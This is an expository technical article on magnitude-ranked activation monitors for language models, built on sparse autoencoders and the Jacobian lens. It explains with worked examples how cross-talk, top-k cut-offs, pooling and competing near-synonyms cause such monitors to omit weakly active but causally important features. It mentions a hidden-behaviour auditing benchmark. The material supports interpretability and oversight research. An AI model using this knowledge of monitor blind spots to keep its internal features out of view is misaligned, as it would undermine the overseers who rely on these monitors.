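# Reliability of magnitude-ranked activation monitors for features in neural networks

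## What a magnitude-ranked monitor does

A magnitude-ranked activation monitor reads the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it runs, scores a large set of candidate features by how strongly each one is active, and shows a person or a program only the top of the ranked list. Researchers use such monitors mostly on large language models, to find information that the model's written output does not contain. The list has to be short because there are tens of thousands to tens of millions of candidates, so the monitor omits every feature that ranks below the cut-off. How much these omissions matter depends on whether weakly active features can affect the output and whether the scores are accurate.

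### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely represents anything a person could name.

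A more useful description treats the activation as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In the account that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If features with directions d₁, d₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is

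x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. The network may compute the strengths from the text in a complicated way. The account is still a hypothesis, but there is evidence for it in word embeddings, which are vectors standing for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Elhage and colleagues also concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the features of a trained network, and so their directions, are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them.

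A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. When features are in superposition, a measurement along one direction also picks up part of whatever lies along neighbouring directions.

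Two feature directions overlap when the cosine between them is nonzero. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) Shi and colleagues review the Welch bound, under which at least one pair among d directions in m dimensions must have a cosine of size √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a standard set of 24,576 feature directions for GPT-2 small, a language model whose activations have 768 entries, which gives a bound of about 0.036. Having more directions than dimensions therefore forces only slight overlap, but the bound allows particular pairs of features to overlap much more.

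With larger overlaps, a monitor can rank an absent feature above one that is present. Suppose three directions of length 1, named s, r and w, have cosines s·r = 0.6, s·w = −0.5 and r·w = 0. Let the activation be 10s + 2w, so that s is strong, w is weak and r is absent. The simplest score for a feature is the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add). The scores are 9 for s, 6 for r and −3 for w, so the absent feature ranks second and the weak one ranks last, with the wrong sign.

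### A monitor built on a sparse autoencoder

A set of feature directions for describing activations is called a dictionary. The usual way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions of a learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. With x for the activation, the two halves of their SAE are

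f = ReLU(Ex + c)  (encoder)

x̂ = Df + b  (decoder)

The matrix E and the offsets c turn the activation x into one number per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero to give f. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The decoder adds up the columns, weighted by f, to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x̂ and also penalises large values in f, which pushes most entries of f to zero. A feature's activation is its entry in f multiplied by the length of its column of D. Without that factor, training could make a feature's activation smaller just by lengthening its column.

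The monitor runs the model on a text, records the activation at the chosen layer and position, encodes it into feature activations, sorts them, and prints the labels of the k largest, called the top-k list. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average token. Its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, and the monitor does not score anything in the remainder.

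Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity directly. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed keeping only the k highest activities in the hidden layer, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought the idea to language models, including a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. In a TopK SAE the encoder becomes

f = TopK(E(x − b))

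where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A monitor built on such an SAE has two cut-offs. If the SAE keeps 128 features and the list shows 50, the feature in 60th place still exists in the stored data, while the one in 200th place was already zero when the sorting began. Gao and colleagues count the removal of small activations as an advantage, since the remaining examples of each feature are easier to interpret. For someone looking for weak signals it is a loss.

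A language model usually writes the feature labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the model receives the documents on which a feature is most active, along with some on which it is least active, and has to describe the pattern. Labels written this way fit strong activations best. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose highest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones also covered other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A low-ranked entry labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" may well reflect something broader than the bridge.

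*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of uncovering hidden behaviours in models, includes a working monitor of this type. The monitor runs the target model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, on 50 prompts, reads layer 50, ranks the SAE features by activation magnitude at each token and keeps the top 50. A second language model then discards features that concern only low-level matters such as syntax, along with token positions whose features do not form a coherent group. Both filters run after the ranking, so they cannot recover a feature outside the top 50.

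### A monitor built on the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) needs no learned dictionary because its candidates are the entries of the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed unembedding matrix U to score every vocabulary token as the next word. An older technique, the logit lens, applies U directly to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works near the end of the network but works less well in earlier layers, because the layers in between also change how the network encodes information.

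The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix J, computed once per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′. The derivative, a Jacobian matrix, records how far each entry of the final vector moves when an entry of the earlier one changes slightly. The average runs over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. Averaging removes the part of the effect that belongs to one particular context and leaves the model's general disposition to say a word, now or later. The readout is

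lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

The monitor multiplies the activation by J, applies the model's usual rescaling (norm), multiplies by U, and sorts the words by score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows that a word's rank depends only on the inner product between the activation and that word's direction, because the rescaling divides every score by the same number. The J-lens list therefore comes from the same calculation as the 9, 6 and −3 above, with one direction per word.

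*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24, although it isn't in the prompt. At layer 25, "legs" and "claws" take its place.

By construction, the candidate list has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the model needs "black hole" as an intermediate step to reach "event horizon", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. A five-word list would have omitted even "black", and a ten-word list would have included it without showing that it referred to a black hole.

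### What the builder has to choose

Studies differ in which layer they read. Templeton and colleagues read the middle of the network, where they expected abstract features. Gao and colleagues read GPT-2 small at three quarters of its depth and GPT-4 at five sixths. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study uncertainty in language models, fixes the layer in advance at two thirds of the depth. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the useful band for the J-lens between about 38% and 92% of the depth; earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next word. Even within a useful band, a monitor that reads a single layer can miss a concept. In the Gemma example, a monitor fixed at layer 25 would have missed the spider by one layer.

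*Token positions and pooling.* A monitor can read every position or only an informative one, such as the last token before an answer. If it reads several, it has to combine their values, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking. Suppose that over 100 tokens one feature reaches 8 at a single token and is zero elsewhere, while another stays at 0.5 throughout. Ranking by maximum puts the first feature ahead, 8 to 0.5, but ranking by mean puts the second ahead, 0.5 to 0.08. A monitor can also count how often a feature ranks among the top features. Gong and colleagues count a concept as found if it reaches the top ten at any layer in a band, a lenient rule that also gives wrong candidates more chances to appear.

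An ordinary ranking uses signed values, but the SAE in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports the lowest-scoring words as well as the highest. Neither variation helps a reader identify the weak feature in the example with s, r and w. By absolute value, w still comes third, and a reader who finds it at the bottom of a signed ranking, with a score of −3, would take it for the opposite of w.

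A magnitude-ranked monitor can report either the k most active features or every feature above a threshold. A top-k list always has k entries, even when nothing of interest is present, and when another feature enters the list, the lowest-ranked one drops off. With a threshold, each feature is flagged independently of the others, but someone has to set the threshold, and the number of alarms varies from text to text.

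### Strength and importance

Both monitors rank features by how strongly they activate. This ranking doesn't show whether a feature affects the model's output, which has to be measured separately.

Ablation removes a feature from the activation, runs the rest of the network on the altered vector, and compares the output with that of a normal run. With an SAE, the experimenter subtracts the feature activation times the feature's direction. With a single direction and no dictionary, the experimenter projects the direction out by subtracting the raw score times the direction. The two procedures agree when no features overlap, but otherwise their results can differ greatly. For example, if the activation is 10s + 2w, subtracting the true contribution of w leaves 10s. If w has a raw score of −3, projecting it out leaves 10s + 5w, which has a raw score of zero for w but contains more of the feature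 than before.

In steering, by contrast, the experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation and watches what changes. This shows what the feature can do at a strength the experimenter chose, which may be far above its strength in ordinary text.

Gradients can estimate the contributions of all features with one backward pass through the network, whereas ablation needs a new run for each feature. The gradient of an output, such as the score of one answer, gives the output's rate of change for a small change in the activation. The inner product of this gradient with a feature's direction estimates the effect of adding one unit of that feature. Multiplying this by the feature's activation gives an attribution, an estimate of the feature's contribution. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which becomes doubtful for large changes.

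Suppose the score of some answer rises by 0.1 for every unit of s and by 5 for every unit of w. Then s, at strength 10, contributes 1, and w, at strength 2, contributes 10, so w has the larger effect despite its smaller activation. Ranking features by magnitude assumes that a larger activation means a more important feature. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, since it reports that the patterns the J-lens reads carry the intermediate steps of multi-step reasoning despite being smaller than other representations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "the activation contains information about it" at the first to "intervening on it changes behaviour" at the fifth. A top-k list by itself is evidence only for the lower levels.

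### Overlap and co-occurrence

The monitor also relies on a feature's score reflecting that feature alone. Shi and colleagues show when this fails by splitting the score into parts. For directions of length 1, a feature's raw score is its own strength, plus cross-talk, plus a residual from whatever the features do not describe. Cross-talk is the sum of every other feature's strength times its cosine with this one. For r, which is absent, the whole score is cross-talk of 0.6 × 10. For w, the cross-talk is −0.5 × 10, which outweighs its true strength of 2. A list of the top two features would therefore include s, which is present, and r, but leave out w. An SAE's encoder can reduce cross-talk by learning to read along directions other than the features' own. The J-lens also allows a joint decomposition, which searches for a few words that together rebuild the activation.

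Overlap is a geometric property that doesn't depend on the text the model reads, whereas co-occurrence, the tendency of two features to be active on the same inputs, does. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is the first minus the second. Either feature is easy to read when it is active alone, but when both are active the activation is 0, the same as when neither is. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, both are active on one in 10,000 inputs. If they always appear together, the activation is always 0 and neither can be detected from it.

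Strong features can mask a weak one, keeping it out of the report, even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose fifty strong features regularly appear alongside a weak one, and all the directions are orthogonal. The monitor scores every feature correctly, but a list of the top fifty still omits the weak one.

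## Whether large activations are the important ones

Whether omitting a weakly active feature from a short list matters much depends on what the feature does. A feature's attribution is x · g, where x is its activation and g is its effect on the output per unit of activation. Sorting by x gives the same order as sorting by attribution if g is about the same for every feature, or if features with a large x also tend to have a large g, but neither condition has to hold. Another reason to rank by magnitude is that a small activation is less likely to mean anything.

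### Noise in small activations

A small score can come from a weak feature or from the interference of strong ones. As a rough calculation, suppose fifty features are active at strength 10, and each has a cosine of 0.036 or −0.036, at random, with the direction of some absent feature. The Welch bound gives a cosine of this size for the GPT-2 small dictionary. The fifty contributions partly cancel, and the absent feature gets a raw score of around 10 × 0.036 × √50, or 2.5, positive or negative. A feature present at strength 2 would be hard to pick out among such scores. A monitor that ranks raw scores, without an SAE's encoder, does not filter out any of this interference.

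Labels also fit small activations less well, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a post about SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-70M, describes the highest activations as typically interpretable and the lowest as typically not. The post's method removes the lowest-activating features and also changes the sparsity penalty from the sum of the activations to the sum of their square roots. The new SAE reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, using fewer features. Because both changes were made at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the removal.

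*From What to How* (2025) measured how the interpretability of SAE features relates to their activation in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It scored each feature's interpretability, which it called clarity, from the 20 ImageNet pictures that activated the feature most. Clarity correlated most strongly with a feature's mean activation on its top five pictures, and less strongly with its mean activation over the whole dataset and the number of pictures on which it was active. This suggests that features that never become very active are harder to interpret than features that do. It doesn't test the low activations of a feature with a high peak, because the clarity score uses only the top pictures.

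A threshold can exploit the same pattern. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps a piece of text as an example of a feature only if the feature's activation on it exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer interpretable features, but of better quality. At a threshold of 15, a standard SAE and a variant with a gated encoder each yielded more than 1,000 interpretable features. According to the paper, the same threshold may be unfair to an SAE that adds up activations from several layers, so anyone who changes the SAE has to set the threshold again.

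The usual automated test of a label can hide the problem because it mixes text fragments on which the feature is most active with random fragments, where activations are usually small. A label can score well by separating the two groups, even if it explains none of the differences among the small activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore also scored labels on random fragments alone, to see how well a label based on the strongest examples explains the whole range. It concluded that its features' high scores were not an artefact of the top examples. The random-only score is the more relevant one for someone who plans to read the lower part of a ranked list.

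Low activations can still be informative. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. They took a feature that responds to sports statistics, grouped articles by its highest activation in each article, and averaged the model's predictions within each group. The average probability of "Sports" was high in every group, including the one with the lowest activations. This result covers only one feature and is a correlation, since an article with sports statistics contains plenty of other evidence that it is about sports. The SAE also keeps only 8 of 6,144 features at each token, so it had discarded the weakest activations before the articles were grouped.

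### What happens when features are removed

A feature with a clear label may still have little effect in the network. One test is to rebuild an activation from only its strongest features and see what changes. In an informal experiment posted online, a researcher did this for the input to an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to take information from. The original head attended to "Mary" and not to "John", and the three strongest SAE features were enough to preserve this pattern. When the researcher replaced "John" with "Martha", preserving the pattern took more features. Plausibly, the strongest features distinguish Mary from John, and those that distinguish Mary from Martha rank lower. The post does not give the number of prompts, so the experiment is only an illustration, but it suggests that the right length for a top-k list depends on how fine a distinction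 the reader needs.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, compared several rankings by ablation. They worked with two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, OpenVLA and π0.5, on four sets of simulated tasks such as placing a bowl on a plate. They ranked SAE features in four ways:

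- The event-aligned ranking looks at short windows around moments when the robot's motion changes, such as a grasp or a release. It favours features whose activation rises, falls or spikes at that moment.
- The window-mean ranking uses a feature's average activation in the same windows.
- The task-mean ranking uses its average activation over all time steps.
- The random ranking draws from the features that were active at least once, leaving out the ones that the other rankings picked.

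They then set the top features to zero one at a time (five per ranking for OpenVLA and three for π0.5) and measured how often the robot still completed its task. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, from a baseline of 68% for OpenVLA and about 96% for π0.5. Ranges cover four layers.

| Part of the model | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
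| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision and language part | −2.7 to −0.7 | −2.2 to 0.0 | −2.8 to −0.2 | −1.0 to −0.3 |
| π0.5, action part | −96.4 to −81.2 | −96.4 to −96.2 | −96.4 to −96.2 | −23.4 to −0.7 |

On OpenVLA, zeroing features with a high average activation affected the robot's performance more than zeroing random ones, but much less than zeroing event-aligned ones. The event-aligned and mean rankings overlapped by only 5%, whereas the two mean rankings shared 95% of their features. Zeroing a feature removes a vector in proportion to its current activation, so zeroing the features with high averages tended to remove more activation, even though it harmed performance less than zeroing the event-aligned ones. The result rests on few features, and three of the five event-aligned ones accounted for nearly all of the drop in performance.

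The experiment is evidence against using a feature's average activation to measure its importance, but it does not show that weak features matter more. The event-aligned score subtracts the average activation in the window but does not divide by the feature's size, so a large swing still outranks a small one. A monitor that ranks features at each time step could catch an event-aligned feature at its peak, if the peak is high enough, while one that averages over the whole run is more likely to miss it.

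The study's best support for magnitude comes from the action part of π0.5. Removing a single feature with a high average activation brought the success rate close to zero, while removing a random one usually had little effect. The event-aligned ranking had no advantage, and at the last of the four layers, removing features chosen by the mean rankings did more damage. Two things weaken this support. The success rate can't fall below zero, so it can't separate rankings that all produce near-total failure. And a feature only had to be active once to qualify for the random ranking, so some of the random picks may have been inactive during most of the test.

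Removing any single feature from the vision and language part had little effect, however Jin and colleagues had ranked it. But when they removed sixteen random active features together at its first layer, success on one set of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8.0%, though the same treatment at layer 16 had almost no effect. Features that are dispensable one by one can therefore be important as a group. Neither a short list nor ablating single features can show this.

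A feature can also have effects that a success rate doesn't measure. In another experiment on the action part of π0.5, the researchers screened six features, half of them random, on each of two bowl-placement tasks. Multiplying one of the random features by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the robot still completed the task in all 30 trials. None of the three rankings had selected this feature. The 1.5-fold increase is closer to ordinary conditions than most steering is.

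### Firing rate and causal effect

How often a feature is active differs from how strongly it activates. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared this firing rate with a causal score in 20 SAEs of four designs. Their score is an attribution, the average size of a feature's activation times its gradient. They count a feature as causal if its score passes a cut-off.

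Before the experiment, Sarkar and Deka set a correlation above 0.70 as their criterion. Over all 20 SAEs, the rank correlation between firing rate and being causal was 0.24. It was +0.74 for TopK SAEs and between −0.70 and −0.10 for the other three designs, in which rarely active features were more likely to count as causal. Sarkar and Deka attribute the positive correlation in TopK SAEs to the TopK rule, which makes a feature active only when its activation is among the largest. This ties how often a feature is active to the average size of its activations, and the causal score depends on size.

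The negative correlations do not show that weak activations are important. The score is an average over all inputs, including those on which the feature is inactive. Suppose one feature is active on half of the inputs, with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, and another is active on 1% of them, with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 10. The scores are 0.5 and 1, so the rare feature ranks higher, partly because its activation is large when it appears. A monitor that sorts by magnitude at each token would place it near the top. Since the score multiplies activation by gradient, the published correlations can't show whether activation or gradient made the rare features causal. They do count against pooling a monitor's results in a way that favours the features active on the most tokens.

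The causal score also has weaknesses. On 1,000 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact patching, which replaces activations with those from another run, but only 0.36 with the effect of setting features to zero. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the SAE's trained encoder with a random projection, the number of features above the cut-off rose from 328 to 3,040. An activation can therefore get a high score without having any learned meaning.

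Another of their measurements supports short lists. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the causal scores were as concentrated as if about 280 features shared the whole effect equally. This number stayed about the same as they enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 features to over a million. So on ordinary text, most features contribute very little. But the measurement doesn't show that the few hundred that matter are also the most strongly active.

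### Easy and hard features

The clearest evidence that a weak feature can be as important as a strong one comes from small networks trained on tasks designed to test this. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two unrelated properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property is the value of one entry, and the hard property is whether four other entries contain an odd number of ones. The trained network computed both without error on strings that were not in its training data, each through a separate output, so the two features have equal roles in its behaviour.

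*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the first paper, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, and the hard one for about 5%. Variance grows with the square of distance, and each feature is present in about half the strings, so the hard feature moves the activation roughly a third as far as the easy one. When the researchers plotted the two directions with the most variance, the points formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature was almost invisible. Even the individual units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one.

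The experimenters then checked that the network uses these directions. For each feature, they computed the average difference between activations with the feature present and activations with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Moving along either direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, except when the change along the hard direction was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took much smaller changes than reversing those about the easy one. In the terms used above, the hard feature has a small x and a large g. This is evidence about a weak feature at its natural strength, because the unaltered network relies on that small difference for every answer about the hard feature.

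The imbalance has several causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first get more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. A network can also compute a complicated property in several ways that produce different activations, which spreads the variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs.

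Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature that is present in a share p of cases and moves the activation by a distance D contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. At the same D, the rarer feature explains 36% as much variance (0.09 against 0.25). This part of the difference affects monitors that look for directions of high variance, but not those that sort feature activations at a single token.

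Transformers, the type of network that language models use, showed similar imbalances. In those trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of a noun accounted for more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. Features with many possible values seem to have an advantage over those with two, which is a problem for a monitor that looks for yes-or-no properties. But the simpler feature is sometimes the weaker one. One family of image networks, ResNets, represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. With one common training algorithm and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training), small networks came to represent the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

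These networks are also much simpler than a language model. They have only two features to find, so a monitor that listed the top two would include both. The imbalance becomes a problem when there are dozens of easy features, which can fill the list and leave out a hard one.

In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers focus on features that give strong signals and overlook others that matter for behaviour. Ablation doesn't fully solve this, because researchers usually choose which features to ablate using the same methods that favour strong signals. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. But they object to ignoring signal strength altogether, because many components of an activation are noise. In their small network, only two dimensions of the last layer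 affect the answers, so a monitor that gave every direction equal weight would show mostly noise.

### The small part of a concept that reaches speech

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of a concept's vector built from J-lens directions held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. To get each vector, the experimenters asked the model to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then used a joint decomposition to find 16 J-lens directions, and split the vector into a part built from those directions and a remainder.

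To test the two parts, the experimenters asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's vector for that of another item in the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping along the J-lens part of the vectors put the new item in the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping along the J-lens directions of the words themselves did so on 88%.

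In a second test, the experimenters told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. At its best strength, the J-lens part led the model to report the planted concept almost as often as the word's own J-lens direction did. The remainder produced few reports, even at strengths several times larger. The experimenters then repeated both tests with the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens scores at their normal values in every layer. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap test and almost to zero in the second test. Its small influence therefore seems to depend on later layers turning it back into the J-lens form.

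Share of variance was thus a very poor guide to which part of the vector controls the answer. But the experimenters had rescaled all the changes to the same size before comparing them. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, and the remainder has about 97% of it, so rescaling strengthens the J-lens part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% and the 5% therefore compare g for the two directions, not x · g, and don't show that the J-lens part would change the answer as often at its natural size.

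Other results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* come closer to natural conditions. In its first example of a swap, the model had chosen soccer. The experimenters subtracted the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction and added an equal amount along "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". They also suppressed the J-lens part of activations, which removed at most a tenth of their variance. The model still spoke fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. A part of the activation that accounts for little of its variance can therefore be necessary at its normal strength.

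The larger part, outside the J-lens directions, also affects the model's output. In one test, the model continued a passage about past events in the past tense, though "past" never appeared among the top J-lens words. The word did appear when the model was asked explicitly when the events took place. The J-lens part has a special role in what the model can report, but J-lens directions are defined by that kind of effect, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the J-lens part matters for everything else.

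The low share of variance matters most for monitors that rely on variance. An SAE trained to reduce squared error gains little from reconstructing a part that holds 6 or 7% of a concept. A J-lens monitor reads that part directly, and the size of a J-lens score is informative. When the experimenters compared ten possible answers in each of fourteen categories, the order of the J-lens scores just before the answer was usually close to the order of the model's preferences. "Soccer" was a strong J-lens entry before the swap, so the experiments do not show that a word far down the J-lens list has much influence on the answer.

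## Separating features whose directions overlap

A monitor can miss a weakly active feature even when the feature strongly affects the output and has its own dictionary entry. A strong feature with an overlapping direction distorts the weak feature's score, and features related to the strong one can fill the monitor's list. Both problems arise because the monitor scores each feature separately. The usual remedy is to decompose the activation into its features jointly.

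### Cross-talk in the raw scores

Multiplying out the inner product shows where cross-talk comes from. With the activation x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, the raw score of feature i is

scoreᵢ = x₁(d₁·dᵢ) + x₂(d₂·dᵢ) + …

One of these terms belongs to feature i itself. It equals xᵢ, because dᵢ has length 1 and so dᵢ·dᵢ = 1. In every other term, the inner product of two directions of length 1 is their cosine. Therefore

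scoreᵢ = xᵢ + the sum over all other features j of xⱼ cos(dⱼ, dᵢ)

The sum is the cross-talk. For the activation 10s + 2w, it changes the scores as follows:

| Feature | Own strength | Cross-talk | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 10 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 9 |
| r | 0 | 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 6 |
| w | 2 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | −3 |

If the monitor passes the scores through a ReLU, w gets a score of zero, the same as an absent feature, so a longer list will not recover it. The stronger s is, the stronger w must be to get a positive score. It needs a strength above 5 when s is 10, and above 10 when s is 20.

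Positive overlap causes the opposite error. If the cosine between s and w were +0.5, w would score 7 when present at strength 2 and 5 when absent. The monitor would list w either way, and a reader could not tell the two cases apart without knowing the strength of s.

An SAE's encoder can undo some of this by reading along other directions. In the example, w's true strength is a fixed combination of the three raw scores:

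(0.5 × 9 − 0.3 × 6 + 0.64 × (−3)) / 0.39 = 2

The same weights give the right answer for every mixture of s, r and w, and an encoder could learn them. This works only because the three directions are linearly independent. When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has entries, no set of fixed linear readings can cancel all the cross-talk, because that would require recovering more independent numbers than the activation contains. The encoder can only reduce cross-talk on typical inputs and use its offsets and the ReLU to suppress the rest.

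According to Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, theory guarantees that a single pass finds the right features only if the largest cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is small, and the concepts behind natural data may overlap more than that. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the SAE's one-pass encoder as trading precision for speed. Sparse coding, the older method, is slower because it solves a new optimisation problem for every input.

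### Competition for places

A weak feature can have the correct score and still be left out of a top-ten list. Suppose the activation is 10s + 4v, where v is at right angles to s, and the dictionary also contains twelve near-synonyms of s, each with a cosine of 0.7 with s and 0 with v. The score of v is correctly 4, but the twelve near-synonyms each score 7 even though none of them is present, so v ranks fourteenth.

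J-lens readouts contain groups of this kind. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read comma-separated lists of 80 words. When it had read only "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A word counted as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in the useful band. When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any one comma, and one or two at any single layer.

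New material also displaces old material in the readout. After eight animal words, a single colour word was enough to fill most of the readout with colours. A monitor that reads only the end of a passage could therefore miss a concept that was prominent a few words earlier.

Cross-talk may not fully explain these groups. The paper's interpretation is that the model represents the shared category through the directions of many member words. In that case, the score for "whale" reflects a feature that is present, and a joint decomposition might rightly keep it. The related words still take up places in the ranking that an unrelated, weaker concept would need.

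When near-synonyms fill the k places in a TopK SAE, they also keep v out of the stored data. Raising k after training does not reliably fix this. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that, on activations from the image model DINOv2, a trained TopK SAE's reconstruction could get worse as k increased. The paper's explanation is that the decoder adapts during training to combinations of exactly k features.

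Training a new SAE to keep more features has a different drawback. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. As the SAEs kept more features per input, recall (the share of a feature's true appearances that the SAE detects) rose, while precision (the share of its detections that are correct) fell. With a larger k, an SAE therefore detects more weak features but also makes more false detections.

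### Matching pursuit

A joint decomposition sets out to find at most k features, with strengths of zero or more, whose sum comes as close as possible to the activation. *Example Selection For Dictionary Learning* (2014) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Practical methods approximate the answer, and matching pursuit is one of the simplest. It repeats three steps:

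1. Score every feature against the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained. At the start this is the whole activation.
2. Pick the feature with the highest score.
3. Subtract that score times the feature's direction from the residual.

For the activation 10s + 2w, the first four rounds are as follows.

| Round | Residual | Score of s | Score of r | Score of w | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
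| 1 | 10s + 2w | 9 | 6 | −3 | s, at 9 |
| 2 | s + 2w | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | w, at 1.5 |
| 3 | s + 0.5w | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0 | s, at 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25s + 0.5w | 0 | 0.15 | 0.375 | w, at 0.375 |

Subtracting s lowers the score of r from 6 to 0.6, because all of r's score came from s, and raises the score of w from −3 to 1.5. One unit of s remains after the first round because w's negative overlap with s had reduced the score of s from 10 to 9. The third round subtracts most of that unit. After four rounds the totals are 9.75 for s and 1.875 for w. Further rounds bring them closer to 10 and 2, and r is never picked.

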